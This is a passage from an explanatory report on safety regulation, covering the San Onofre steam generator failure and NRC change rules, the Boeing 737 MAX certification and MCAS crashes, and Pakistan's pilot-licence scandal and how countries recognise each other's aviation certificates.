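San Onofre's original steam generators were wearing out, and Edison expected to spend about $680 million replacing them. For the replacements, Mitsubishi used a tube alloy that resists corrosion better but conducts heat less well, so each steam generator needed at least 10 percent more tube surface. The new design had 9,727 tubes, up from 9,350, in a vessel of the same height and upper diameter. Mitsubishi packed the tubes more tightly and left out a support cylinder.

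Edison told the NRC in June 2006 that it would replace the steam generators under 50.59. It sought amendments only for changes to the technical specifications on tube inspection and repair and on peak pressure in the containment building after an accident. This was the usual approach. Of the 65 plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 50.59 since 1989, and six had done so after an amendment. In 2009 NRC inspectors chose Edison's evaluation for Unit 2 as one of 35 items to check, and found nothing wrong.

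### The leak and its cause

On January 31, 2012, operators at Unit 3 detected a leak from a steam generator that had been running for 11 months, and shut the reactor down. Edison estimated that the release could have given a member of the public 0.00005 millirem of radiation, one two-millionth of the annual limit. But more than 100 tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight of them failed pressure tests, which meant those eight might have burst in some accidents. Unit 2, which was already shut for refueling, had two tubes with similar wear.

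The damage was near the top of the steam generator, where the tubes bend into a U. Steam flowing fast enough across a bundle of tubes can set off a violent vibration called fluid-elastic instability. Designers guard against this by calculating a stability ratio, which is the speed of the flow divided by the speed at which the instability would begin. The ratio must stay below 1. Mitsubishi calculated that it would be no more than 0.5, so the instability could begin if the steam flowed twice as fast as expected.

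Mitsubishi's computer program had underestimated the speed. A different program that the company used later gave speeds about three times as high, according to NRC's *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2012), and other manufacturers' calculations gave speeds up to four times as high. The tubes also vibrated in a direction that designers had not planned for. Bars between the tubes were meant to stop them from moving sideways, out of the plane of the U, and the industry had assumed that the bars would also prevent movement within that plane. No steam generator was known to have failed this way before.

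Edison's auditors found weaknesses in how Mitsubishi controlled its designs, and Edison imposed extra oversight until May 2006. The NRC (2013) found that Edison's staff had repeatedly questioned the flow program but accepted the design anyway. Mitsubishi's own consultants had also raised concerns, not all of which Mitsubishi rigorously evaluated. The NRC cited Edison for failing to verify the design. It rated the violation white, meaning low to moderate significance, for Unit 3 and green for Unit 2.

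### From the leak to the closure

In March 2012 the NRC sent Edison a letter confirming what the company had agreed to do before restarting either reactor. That October, Edison proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70 percent power for 150 days and then inspecting the tubes again.

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC was in effect amending the license through this exchange of letters, and that the public therefore had a right to a hearing. In April 2013 Edison requested an amendment to limit Unit 2 to 70 percent power, and the NRC proposed a finding of no significant hazards. On May 13 a panel of the agency's judges agreed with Friends of the Earth that the exchange of letters was in effect a license amendment.

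Less than four weeks later, on June 7, Edison announced that it would close both reactors permanently. Edison gave no reason in its formal letter to the NRC, but the ruling had made a long delay more likely. The NRC's commissioners later set the ruling aside because the closure had made it moot.

### Should Edison have needed a full amendment?

Friends of the Earth also said that Edison had broken the 50.59 rule by installing the steam generators without an amendment. The NRC Office of the Inspector General did not decide whether it had, but found that the NRC had no assurance that its inspectors were right to accept Edison's evaluation in 2009. Edison's screening had left out at least 14 changed methods of calculation. Edison had also switched computer programs for one stress calculation. The rule allows a new method if the NRC has approved it for the "intended application", but the inspectors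 had accepted approval for "similar" applications.

The eighth criterion did not cover the calculation that failed. An NRC inspector explained that San Onofre's safety report had never described how engineers modeled the flow in the original steam generators, so Edison had no described method to depart from. The rule therefore gives a utility more freedom where its safety report has less detail. The NRC was also slow to check these reports. Staff had reviewed only five of 21 sampled updates from various plants within the agency's 90-day limit.

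NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* (2015) formally concluded that Edison had not needed a license amendment. The agency acknowledged the gaps in Edison's paperwork but said it was not worth more staff time to establish whether any of them were further violations. That is understandable for a closed plant, but it leaves the conclusion less certain than it sounds.

NRC officials disagreed about whether an amendment review would have caught the vibration problem. A former deputy head of the regional office said the design was fundamentally flawed and the agency would not have approved it. His successor doubted that a review would have caught the problem, because reviewers may accept the result of a utility's model without finding an error in it. The acting head of the NRC's reactor office also doubted it, and added that the amendment rule was meant to protect safety, not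 to save a company from a bad investment. A more senior official thought reviewers could have found the problem.

An amendment review would probably have caught the flaw only if the NRC had done its own calculations, which it could have done but didn't have to. The NRC's guidance for reviewers was vague about tube vibration, and the industry did not expect the kind that occurred. Mitsubishi also had a 2002 report in which its program and a widely used alternative both agreed well with test results, which might have reassured a reviewer. But when NRC inspectors ran the alternative program on San Onofre's design in 2012, it showed much faster flow than Mitsubishi's program had.

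The NRC's own staff review defended the 50.59 rule. In *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*, Dapas, Dean and Tracy (2015) pointed out that the rule determines whether the NRC must approve a change, and that the utility must first verify the design under separate rules. They also rejected the complaint that a utility might design a change specifically to avoid a license amendment. They considered this acceptable because a change that stays within the rule's criteria has little effect on safety.

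The staff did find that better technical guidance was needed. None of the eight criteria covers the size or complexity of a change, and San Onofre's steam generators appear to have operated outside the conditions in which earlier ones had succeeded. The staff proposed comparing new steam generators with proven designs and examining the unusual ones in detail. This seems better than requiring a license amendment for every replacement, since most of the earlier ones had worked well.

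### When the NRC wants the change

The 50.59 rule covers changes that a utility wants to make. When the NRC wants to require a change, it usually has to satisfy the backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109. A backfit is a change to an existing plant, or to the way a utility runs it, that results from a new NRC requirement or a new interpretation of an old one. The NRC must show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, and that the benefit justifies the cost. The FAA, by contrast, can order changes to aircraft in service through airworthiness directives.

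The cost test does not apply if the plant is breaking existing requirements, or if the change is necessary for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety that the Atomic Energy Act requires. It also does not apply when the NRC redefines that minimum. In 1987 a federal court struck down an earlier version of the rule because it could have let the agency consider costs when deciding what adequate protection required. The NRC issued a corrected version in 1988.

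Whether a change must pass a cost test therefore depends on which category it falls into. After the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC decided that adequate protection required plants to be able to cope with a long loss of power. It ordered the necessary equipment and plans in 2012 without a cost test. Its staff also proposed filters for the containment vents of some older reactors, but the benefits they could quantify were smaller than the cost, and the commissioners ended that effort in 2015.

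The backfit rule protects utilities from a regulator that repeatedly changes its requirements after they have spent billions of dollars on a plant. However, it also lets old plants keep features that the NRC might not accept in a new one. The rule's cost test is unreliable when the risk estimate behind it is wrong. The estimate for Davis-Besse, for example, left out the corrosion.

### Renewing a license to 60 or 80 years

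A first renewal can extend a reactor's license from 40 years to 60, and a second, which the NRC calls a subsequent renewal, can extend it to 80. Under 10 CFR Part 54, the NRC reviews how the utility will manage aging in long-lived parts that do their job without moving, such as the reactor vessel, pipes, steam generators and containment building. The utility must also update calculations that assumed a 40-year life, such as those that predict how brittle radiation will make the vessel. The NRC also reviews the environmental effects, and the public can request a hearing.

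License renewal does not reconsider whether the NRC would license the same plant today. The review leaves out moving parts such as pump motors, because routine testing and maintenance should reveal their wear. It also leaves out emergency plans, security and the quality of the utility's management, which the NRC oversees continuously. The plant's existing design basis carries over, including changes the utility made under 50.59. If San Onofre had applied for renewal, the NRC would have examined how Edison planned to monitor tube wear, but not whether the new steam generators should have required a license amendment.

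This approach makes sense if a plant still matches its documents and the NRC's inspections are working. At Millstone, neither was true for years.

Most American reactors are more than 40 years old and run on renewed licenses, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. In May 2026 the NRC reported that it had recently renewed the licenses of 18 reactors, totaling nearly 17,000 megawatts, for another 20 years. It reviewed the Robinson plant in South Carolina in less than 12 months, its fastest review ever. Executive Order 14300 now limits these reviews to 12 months, and the NRC (2026) said in March that its staff had considerably shortened the environmental documents and the time needed to prepare them. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* lists the Cooper plant in Nebraska among those seeking a subsequent renewal.

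The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026 would double the maximum length of a renewal to 40 years. It is one of 17 measures in the package, according to Power Magazine. One renewal could extend a reactor's license from 40 years to 80, so the utility would not need a second application. But the NRC would lose the formal review at 60 years, and the public would lose the chance to request a hearing on it. The NRC would have to rely on its regular inspections, which it is also cutting back, to find out whether a utility's plans for managing the reactor's aging were working.

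## Boeing 737 MAX: changing an aircraft after it is certified

One Boeing 737 MAX airliner crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard the two planes. In both crashes, software reacted to false readings from a sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's consent.

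The FAA approved the MAX in March 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. At San Onofre, people disputed whether a changed design needed the regulator's approval. The MAX clearly needed approval, but much of it did not have to meet the latest safety standards.

### Which year's standards apply

A manufacturer that wants to sell a new version of an approved aircraft usually applies for an amended type certificate, which adds the new version to the existing approval. It needs a new certificate only if the change in "design, power, thrust, or weight" is so extensive that the FAA would have to check nearly everything again.

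The changed product rule decides which standards the new version must meet. The FAA adopted it in 2000 because manufacturers were designing fewer aircraft from scratch and making more changes to old ones, as FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains. In general, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, the manufacturer may use an older standard in three cases:

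- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The change does not affect the part in question.
- Meeting the latest standard would not materially improve safety, or would be impractical.

A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original approval.

Boeing applied to certify the MAX in January 2012, under pressure to match a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, counts 201 changes that Boeing's paperwork described as significant compared with the previous 737. In July 2012 the FAA found that the MAX as a whole was a significant change, so Boeing had to justify each exception.

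One exception concerned how the aircraft warns its crew. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. The 737 had no such system, and Boeing acknowledged in a June 2012 presentation that the 737's alerts would not meet the latest rule. Boeing proposed arguing that the cost of meeting it was out of proportion to the safety benefit, and asked finance staff for help with "how to structure our cost story". The FAA granted the exception.

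Experts disagreed about whether a new type certificate would have made the MAX safer. A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule, but that the process did not adequately consider the combined effects of many separate changes. A committee set up by the Transportation Department asked experts whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny, and all of them said it would not have. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect".

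The engineer has a point about the alerts, since the latest standard would have required better ones. The argument is weaker for the software that caused the crashes. That software was a new function, so current standards should have applied to it under either kind of certificate, and those standards let Boeing assume that pilots would react within seconds.

### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s. Because the 737 sits low to the ground, Boeing mounted them farther forward and higher on the wing, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions. An aircraft whose nose rises too far can stall, meaning its wings stop producing enough lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter that tendency to pitch up. MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail,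 to push the nose down.

MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single fault could activate it.

The first version of MCAS activated only in unusual high-speed maneuvers, when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect. The new version no longer depended on g-force and could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees at a time. If the pilots corrected the movement with the switches on their controls, MCAS could activate again five seconds later.

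Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical. It expected pilots to treat a malfunction as a runaway stabilizer, a fault they already trained for. Federal guidance assumed pilots would react within four seconds. But in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers about this result, and no rule required it to.

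Boeing also had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. The company was marketing the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training. At a meeting in 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact".

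Hours after the managers approved the redesign in 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew, but the engineers responsible for certifying the system did not. According to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS.

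### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates some of the checks to the manufacturer's employees. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually, and they reported to the agency. In 2009 Boeing came under a newer arrangement, called an Organization Designation Authorization, in which the FAA authorizes the company rather than each individual, and the company selects and manages the employees.

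Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016, while it was seeking certification for the MAX. Of the respondents, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not show how often pressure changed a finding. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives examples of information that did not leave Boeing. One representative asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

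Many FAA employees also had doubts. In a draft survey from February 2020, 43 percent of respondents in the agency's safety organization said it delegated too much, and 49 percent believed that nobody would address safety concerns.

By 2016, Boeing was responsible for 87 percent of the certification work on the MAX, according to the inspector general's figure reported in Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The often-repeated figure of 96 percent is a little too high for the MAX. It comes from 2019 press reports about Boeing's work in general in 2018, the year after the FAA approved the first MAX. Boeing's share was not unusual, since AVweb's *FAA Doesnt Do Most Aircraft Certification Work* cites an earlier GAO estimate of more than 90 percent for the whole industry.

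A percentage also does not show how much of the work was routine and how much was dangerous. It mattered more that Boeing's share included the plans for the flight controls and stabilizer, which covered MCAS. The FAA could have kept those plans for its own engineers, but it did not understand the system well enough to see why it should.

### The first crash and the emergency directive

On October 28, 2018, a mechanic replaced an angle-of-attack sensor on a MAX that belonged to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. Xtra Aerospace, an FAA-certified repair station in Florida, had rebuilt the replacement. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized what was happening and told the crew to use two switches that cut electric power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in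 the maintenance log.

The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft as Flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA later revoked Xtra's certificate, citing missing repair records and other failings.

The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive only if it finds that an aircraft or part is unsafe and that others of the same design are likely to have or develop the same problem. Nobody may then fly an aircraft that does not comply. The agency issues a few hundred directives a year. It usually asks for public comment first, but in an emergency it can send a directive straight to owners and operators.

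Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave airlines three days to add instructions to the MAX's flight manual. If a false sensor reading made the stabilizer push the nose down, pilots were to cut electric power to the stabilizer and move it with a hand wheel. The directive did not mention MCAS, which Boeing first named to airlines in a message a few days later.

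The directive changed the manual but not the aircraft. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a design fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The agency judged the risk over the next few months acceptable and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The NRC had used similar reasoning when it let Davis-Besse run for seven more weeks.

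### The second crash and the grounding

On March 10, 2019, an angle-of-attack sensor failed just after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated. The pilots cut the stabilizer's power, as the directive required. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the hand wheel too hard to turn. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people aboard.

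Some commentators blamed the pilots. The NTSB accepted that MCAS had helped cause the Ethiopian crash but argued that the crew could have recovered, partly by controlling the plane's speed. The captains in both crashes were licensed and had more than 5,000 hours in 737s. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash survived the fault, although it took a third pilot to recognize it. The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes is a better argument against relying on pilots, because the estimate was that high even though it assumed nearly all of them would respond correctly.

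China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did, even though foreign regulators usually follow the FAA's lead on American aircraft. The FAA grounded it on March 13 with an emergency order rather than an airworthiness directive.

The FAA lifted the US grounding on November 18, 2020, after 20 months, and issued a directive listing what airlines had to do before each aircraft could carry passengers again. They had to install software that compares readings from both sensors, activates MCAS only once for each high reading, and lets pilots overpower it. They also had to separate some wiring, test the sensors and make a trial flight. Pilots now needed simulator training, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid. According to HSToday, the FAA made the findings on the design changes itself instead of delegating them.

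Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA. In January 2021 the company agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement, most of it compensation for airlines. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025 at the Justice Department's request. Mark Forkner, the technical pilot who had dealt with the FAA over the manual, was the only person to stand trial. A jury acquitted him in 2022.

### What Congress changed

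Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on important new features.

The law partly restored the older arrangement for delegation. Companies still choose the employees who act for the FAA, but the agency must approve each one, and the law forbids managers from interfering with their work. This seems a sensible response to the 2016 survey, although the employees still depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

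The changed product rule has proved harder to revise. The law told the FAA to reconsider when a change should require a new type certificate, and in April 2024 the agency set up the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee to advise it. The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) was still proposing definitions of terms such as "impractical" in July of that year. The committee also wants the FAA to attach conditions to some exceptions and to let the public comment on them. As of mid-August 2026, the rule still contained the exceptions Boeing had used.

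In December 2022, Congress made an exception for Boeing. The 2020 law would have stopped the FAA from approving any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after that month, and two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval. Congress exempted them on condition that Boeing add other safeguards to the whole MAX family. The FAA approved the larger of the two, the MAX 10, on October 20, 2026, again through an amended type certificate, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026). The approval started a three-year deadline for upgrading MAX aircraft already in service in the United States. Boeing (2026) announced that the MAX 10 has an improved angle-of-attack system.

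### The door plug

On January 5, 2024, minutes after an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 left Portland, Oregon, a panel blew out of its side. Nobody died. The panel was a door plug, which fills the opening for an exit that some seating layouts don't need. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed the four bolts that secured it so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody recorded the removal or put the bolts back.

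The approved design was sound, but this aircraft did not match it, so the failure was in production, which the FAA licenses through a company's production certificate. The NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its factory workers, and criticized the FAA's oversight of Boeing. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024) obtained a May 2024 survey of Boeing staff in which only 47 percent answered favorably when asked whether their teams kept up their standards under schedule pressure.

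The day after the blowout, the FAA issued an emergency directive that grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. A directive suited this problem much better than the MCAS problem, because a mechanic can check for a missing bolt and replace it.

Taking the authority to issue airworthiness certificates away from Boeing had not prevented the accident. Since 2019 the FAA had issued them itself for every new MAX, including this one. Its inspectors checked finished aircraft, and by then the cabin wall hid the place where the bolts should have been.

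### Relaxing the limits

After the blowout, the FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. By late 2026 it had eased the cap and returned Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates.

| Restriction | Imposed | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the FAA issues airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft | 2019 | Boeing issued them in alternate weeks from September 2025 and could issue all of them from July 2026 |
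| Only the FAA issues them for new 787s | 2022 | On the same dates |
| MAX production limited to 38 a month | 2024 | Raised to 42 in 2025 and 47 in 2026 |

The FAA had never withdrawn Boeing's wider authorization to make findings on its behalf, and it renewed that authorization for three years from June 2025 (FAA, 2025). The agency argued that letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again would free FAA inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The door plug failure supports that argument, since an inspector on the factory floor would have had a better chance of noticing the missing bolts than one looking at the finished aircraft.

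The evidence for trusting Boeing with the certificates is weaker. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA found comparable production quality in the weeks when Boeing issued them and the weeks when the FAA did. That suggests Boeing's inspectors were no more lenient than the government's, at least while the company knew the FAA was comparing them. But if both groups looked only at finished aircraft, they could have missed the same hidden faults.

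Boeing aims to build 52 MAX aircraft a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Its wing production has lagged, so regulation is no longer the only limit on its output. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the FAA had added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett, Washington, where the company has opened another assembly line. Boeing must still pass an FAA audit before it can deliver aircraft from that line.

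## Pakistan's pilot licenses and how countries recognize each other's certificates

In June 2020, Pakistan's aviation minister announced that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots might have cheated to get their licenses. Within three weeks, the European Union, Britain and the United States had barred Pakistan International Airlines (PIA), the national carrier. Pakistan later cleared about two-thirds of the 262 pilots, but PIA did not fly to Europe again until January 2025.

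The foreign governments were reacting more to Pakistan's regulator than to the pilots it had licensed. International aviation depends on countries accepting each other's licenses, and these governments no longer trusted Pakistan's.

### What the Chicago Convention requires

A long flight can cross a dozen countries, and they could hardly all examine the aircraft and its crew. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, gives this responsibility to the country where the aircraft is registered. That country issues the airworthiness certificate and either licenses the crew or formally accepts ("renders valid") licenses from elsewhere.

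Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, member countries must recognize each other's pilot licenses and aircraft certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the convention's minimum standards. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets those standards. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* explains that aircraft and pilots therefore don't need a new certificate from every country they fly to or over.

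The convention limits this duty in a few ways:

- Under Article 32, a country may refuse to let its own citizens fly over its territory on a foreign license.
- Under Article 39, if an aircraft or crew member falls short of an international standard, the certificate or license must list the shortfalls.
- Under Article 40, an aircraft or person with such a note needs permission from each country they enter.

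Article 83 bis, a later addition to the convention, deals with leased aircraft. An airliner registered in Ireland may spend years flying for an airline in Asia, where Irish inspectors seldom see it. The article lets Ireland transfer some of its duties, including those for airworthiness and crew licenses, to the airline's home country if both countries agree.

Article 33 does not settle who decides whether a country meets the minimum standards. Articles 39 and 40 rely on the issuing country to report its own shortfalls, but a country with a failing regulator may not know that it has any.

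Recognition under Article 33 also covers only visiting aircraft and crews. France must normally accept a Pakistani-registered aircraft with a Pakistani crew when it lands in Paris. But a Pakistani pilot who wants a permanent job flying French-registered aircraft must convert to a European license, which usually takes further training and tests. Similarly, before a French airline can register a foreign model of aircraft in France, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must validate the design by reviewing the original approval and issuing its own. Agreements between EASA and the FAA let each rely on much of the other's work.

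### From 262 suspect pilots to 82

On May 22, 2020, a PIA Airbus crashed into houses in Karachi and killed 98 people. Investigators blamed human error, but both pilots held valid licenses, according to *Pakistani pilots working in 10 countries have valid licences, says Aviation Division* in The News.

A month later the aviation minister, Ghulam Sarwar Khan, announced that Pakistan would ground the 262 pilots. Daily Times' *Govt announces to ground 262 pilots with dubious credentials* reported that 141 of them worked for PIA, making up about a third of its pilots. The government suspected that 121 of the 262 had someone else take one exam for them, and that others had faked two or more. Dawn's *Licences issue closed on probe completion* reported that the suspicions came from an outside inquiry, which had found anomalies in computer-based exams held between 2010 and 2018.

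The pilots' union rejected the list as full of discrepancies and demanded a judicial investigation (Business Recorder's *Pakistani pilots question government list of ‘dubious’ pilots* carried its objections). The government's own review then removed most of the names. A report to a court in December 2020, which the newspaper Dawn summarized, accounted for the 262 as follows:

| Outcome | Pilots |
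|---|---|
| Cleared | 172 |
| License canceled after the review | 50 |
| License suspended | 32 |
| License already canceled before the inquiry | 2 |
| Died before the inquiry | 3 |
| Still under review | 3 |

The review therefore found against 82 pilots, just under 10 percent of the 860. According to Dawn's *68pc pilots cleared in scrutiny*, the 32 with suspended licenses already held a commercial license but had cheated in the exam for an airline transport license, the highest grade.

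By then a much larger figure had spread abroad. Dawn's *EASA asks 32 member countries not to schedule pilots holding ‘fake’ licences* (2020) reported that in early July EASA had written to its 32 member countries that about 40 percent of Pakistan's airline pilot licenses were false or did not meet ICAO standards. Even the minister's count of 262 pilots was lower, at 30 percent of the total.

The lower number was not entirely reassuring, because clearing a pilot meant checking the license against the records of Pakistan's Civil Aviation Authority. In July 2020 Pakistan's Supreme Court, in an order that the Sindh High Court later quoted, found the authority "in a state of disarray". Its computers had reportedly been hacked, some of its employees were compromised, and it had no system for keeping its records secure.

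### Why other countries grounded the airline

EASA advised its members not to schedule pilots with suspect Pakistani licenses, and airlines in ten places, including Turkey, Qatar and Hong Kong, asked Pakistan to prove that their pilots' licenses were valid. On June 30 EASA also suspended PIA's authorization to fly to Europe, though it could have barred only the pilots on the list. It doubted that Pakistan's authorities could ensure that the country's airlines always met international standards, according to its statement in Aviation Week's *EASA Suspends Pakistani Airlines’ Operating Authority*.

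This was a blunt response, since it also kept properly licensed pilots out of Europe. But EASA could not examine PIA's pilots itself and had little reason to rely on Pakistan's word about which licenses were genuine, so it used what it could control, the airline's permission to enter. Britain also barred PIA, and in 2021 extended the ban to every airline that Pakistan certifies.

The FAA told the US Transportation Department on June 30 that PIA's American flights should end, and the department stopped them by withdrawing its permission. PIA had flown seven of the 12 special flights it was allowed to run during the pandemic, according to Air Freight News. On July 15 the FAA (2020) lowered Pakistan's safety rating from Category 1 to Category 2. As ch-aviation's *FAA downgrades Pakistan to Category 2* explains, the downgrade only prevented Pakistani airlines from adding services.

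None of this proves that the cheating made flying more dangerous. The Karachi pilots had valid licenses. The fraud involved written exams, and airlines also test pilots in simulators. Comparing the flying records of the 82 pilots with those of their colleagues would better show what the exams contribute to safety.

### How Pakistan got back in

ICAO relaxed its position first. After an audit in late 2021, it withdrew its "significant safety concern", the most serious public warning it issues, about Pakistan's licensing of aviation personnel. EASA called this an important step but kept PIA suspended, according to ch-aviation's *EU retains ban on Pakistani carriers despite ICAO audit*. ICAO's warning concerned licensing, while EASA also wanted to know whether Pakistan was supervising its airlines properly.

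| Restriction | Imposed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| EASA suspension of PIA | June 2020 | Lifted November 2024; flights resumed January 2025 |
| British ban | PIA in 2020, all Pakistani airlines in 2021 | Lifted July 2025; PIA flights resumed October 2025 |
| ICAO safety concern about licensing | 2020 | Withdrawn after the audit of late 2021 |
| US withdrawal of PIA's flight permission | July 2020 | Pakistan still seeking direct flights in May 2026 |
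| FAA Category 2 rating | July 2020 | Pakistan absent from the FAA's list by April 2025 |

Pakistan attributes the European and British decisions to reforms of its regulator. It reports in ICAO's *Pakistan Civil Aviation Authority Initiatives on Technical Support and Assistance* (2025) that it hired experienced inspectors from the industry, raised their age limit to 70, and built software to track whether airlines had corrected the faults that inspectors found. Foreign experts observed some of its inspections of major airlines. None of these measures deals specifically with pilot exams, so by Pakistan's account, better inspection of airlines helped end a scandal about individual licenses.

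After Britain removed Pakistan from its air safety list, each Pakistani airline still had to apply for a permit before flying there (The Express Tribune, *UK removes Pakistan from air safety list*, 2025). PIA resumed flights to London in March 2026 and scheduled a Birmingham service from December 1, aiming for 23 weekly flights between the two countries (Fareedi, *PIA to launch three direct weekly Islamabad-Birmingham flights from Dec 1*, 2026).

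The United States has moved more slowly. FAA officials spent a week assessing Pakistan's regulator in September 2025 and planned another visit for January 2026, according to Arab News' *Aviation watchdog wraps up Pakistan safety review* (2025). In May 2026, Pakistan's interior minister was still pressing an American diplomat for direct flights, according to The News' *Naqvi says govt seeks swift launch of Pakistan-US direct flights* (2026).

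### Checking a country instead of a pilot or an aircraft

ICAO has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. OPSGROUP, a network of flight crews and dispatchers, lists the eight elements that ICAO's auditors examine, which include a country's aviation laws, the training of its inspectors, its licensing procedures, and whether it resolves the safety problems it finds. A country's score is the share of audit questions it answers satisfactorily. ICAO can publicize a serious weakness, but it can't ground an airline.

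The FAA can restrict foreign airlines' access to the American market. It began assessing foreign regulators in 1992 and publishing the results in 1994. It rates countries, not individual airlines. A country is rated Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards for overseeing airlines and Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country cannot add American routes or carry passengers under an American airline's flight numbers.

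Thailand spent a decade with a low rating, Category 2, partly because its regulator was short of technical staff, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). Mexico regained the top rating in a little over two years with help from visiting FAA experts, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023).

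The FAA tightened the program in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2022). When it notifies a Category 1 country that it plans a reassessment over safety concerns, it now freezes that country's services to the United States at current levels. It also removes countries from the list after two years without relevant flights or technical cooperation, because old ratings are unreliable. This removal rule probably explains why Pakistan does not appear in the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). An unrated country needs a fresh assessment before its airlines can start flying to the United States.

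The European Union has kept a public list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission decides who goes on it, with advice from a committee of national experts. The Commission can ban one airline or every airline that a country certifies. A foreign airline also needs an authorization from EASA, which PIA lost. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Dawn that no Pakistani airline was on the banned list while PIA was still suspended. In December 2024, by contrast, Air Tanzania was refused an authorization and also went on the list, according to AviTrader (2024).

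### Do countries with better audits have fewer accidents?

As evidence for its ratings, the FAA cites the fact that two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, while about 90 percent of rated countries were in Category 1 by 2022. These figures measure compliance rather than accidents, and they cover different groups of countries because the FAA drops inactive ones from the list.

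Regional averages do suggest a link between audit scores and accidents. African countries long had both the lowest average scores in ICAO's audits and the highest accident rate of any region. But a country that can't pay enough inspectors is also likely to have older aircraft, poorer runways and less radar coverage, so this correlation can't separate the effects of oversight and money.

Pakistan's case raises doubts about how well the ratings reflect problems with licensing. The country was still in Category 1 when the minister made his announcement, although the suspect exams went back as far as 2010. Its rating had given other countries no warning that some pilots might have had someone else take their exams.

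### The 737 MAX and trust in the FAA

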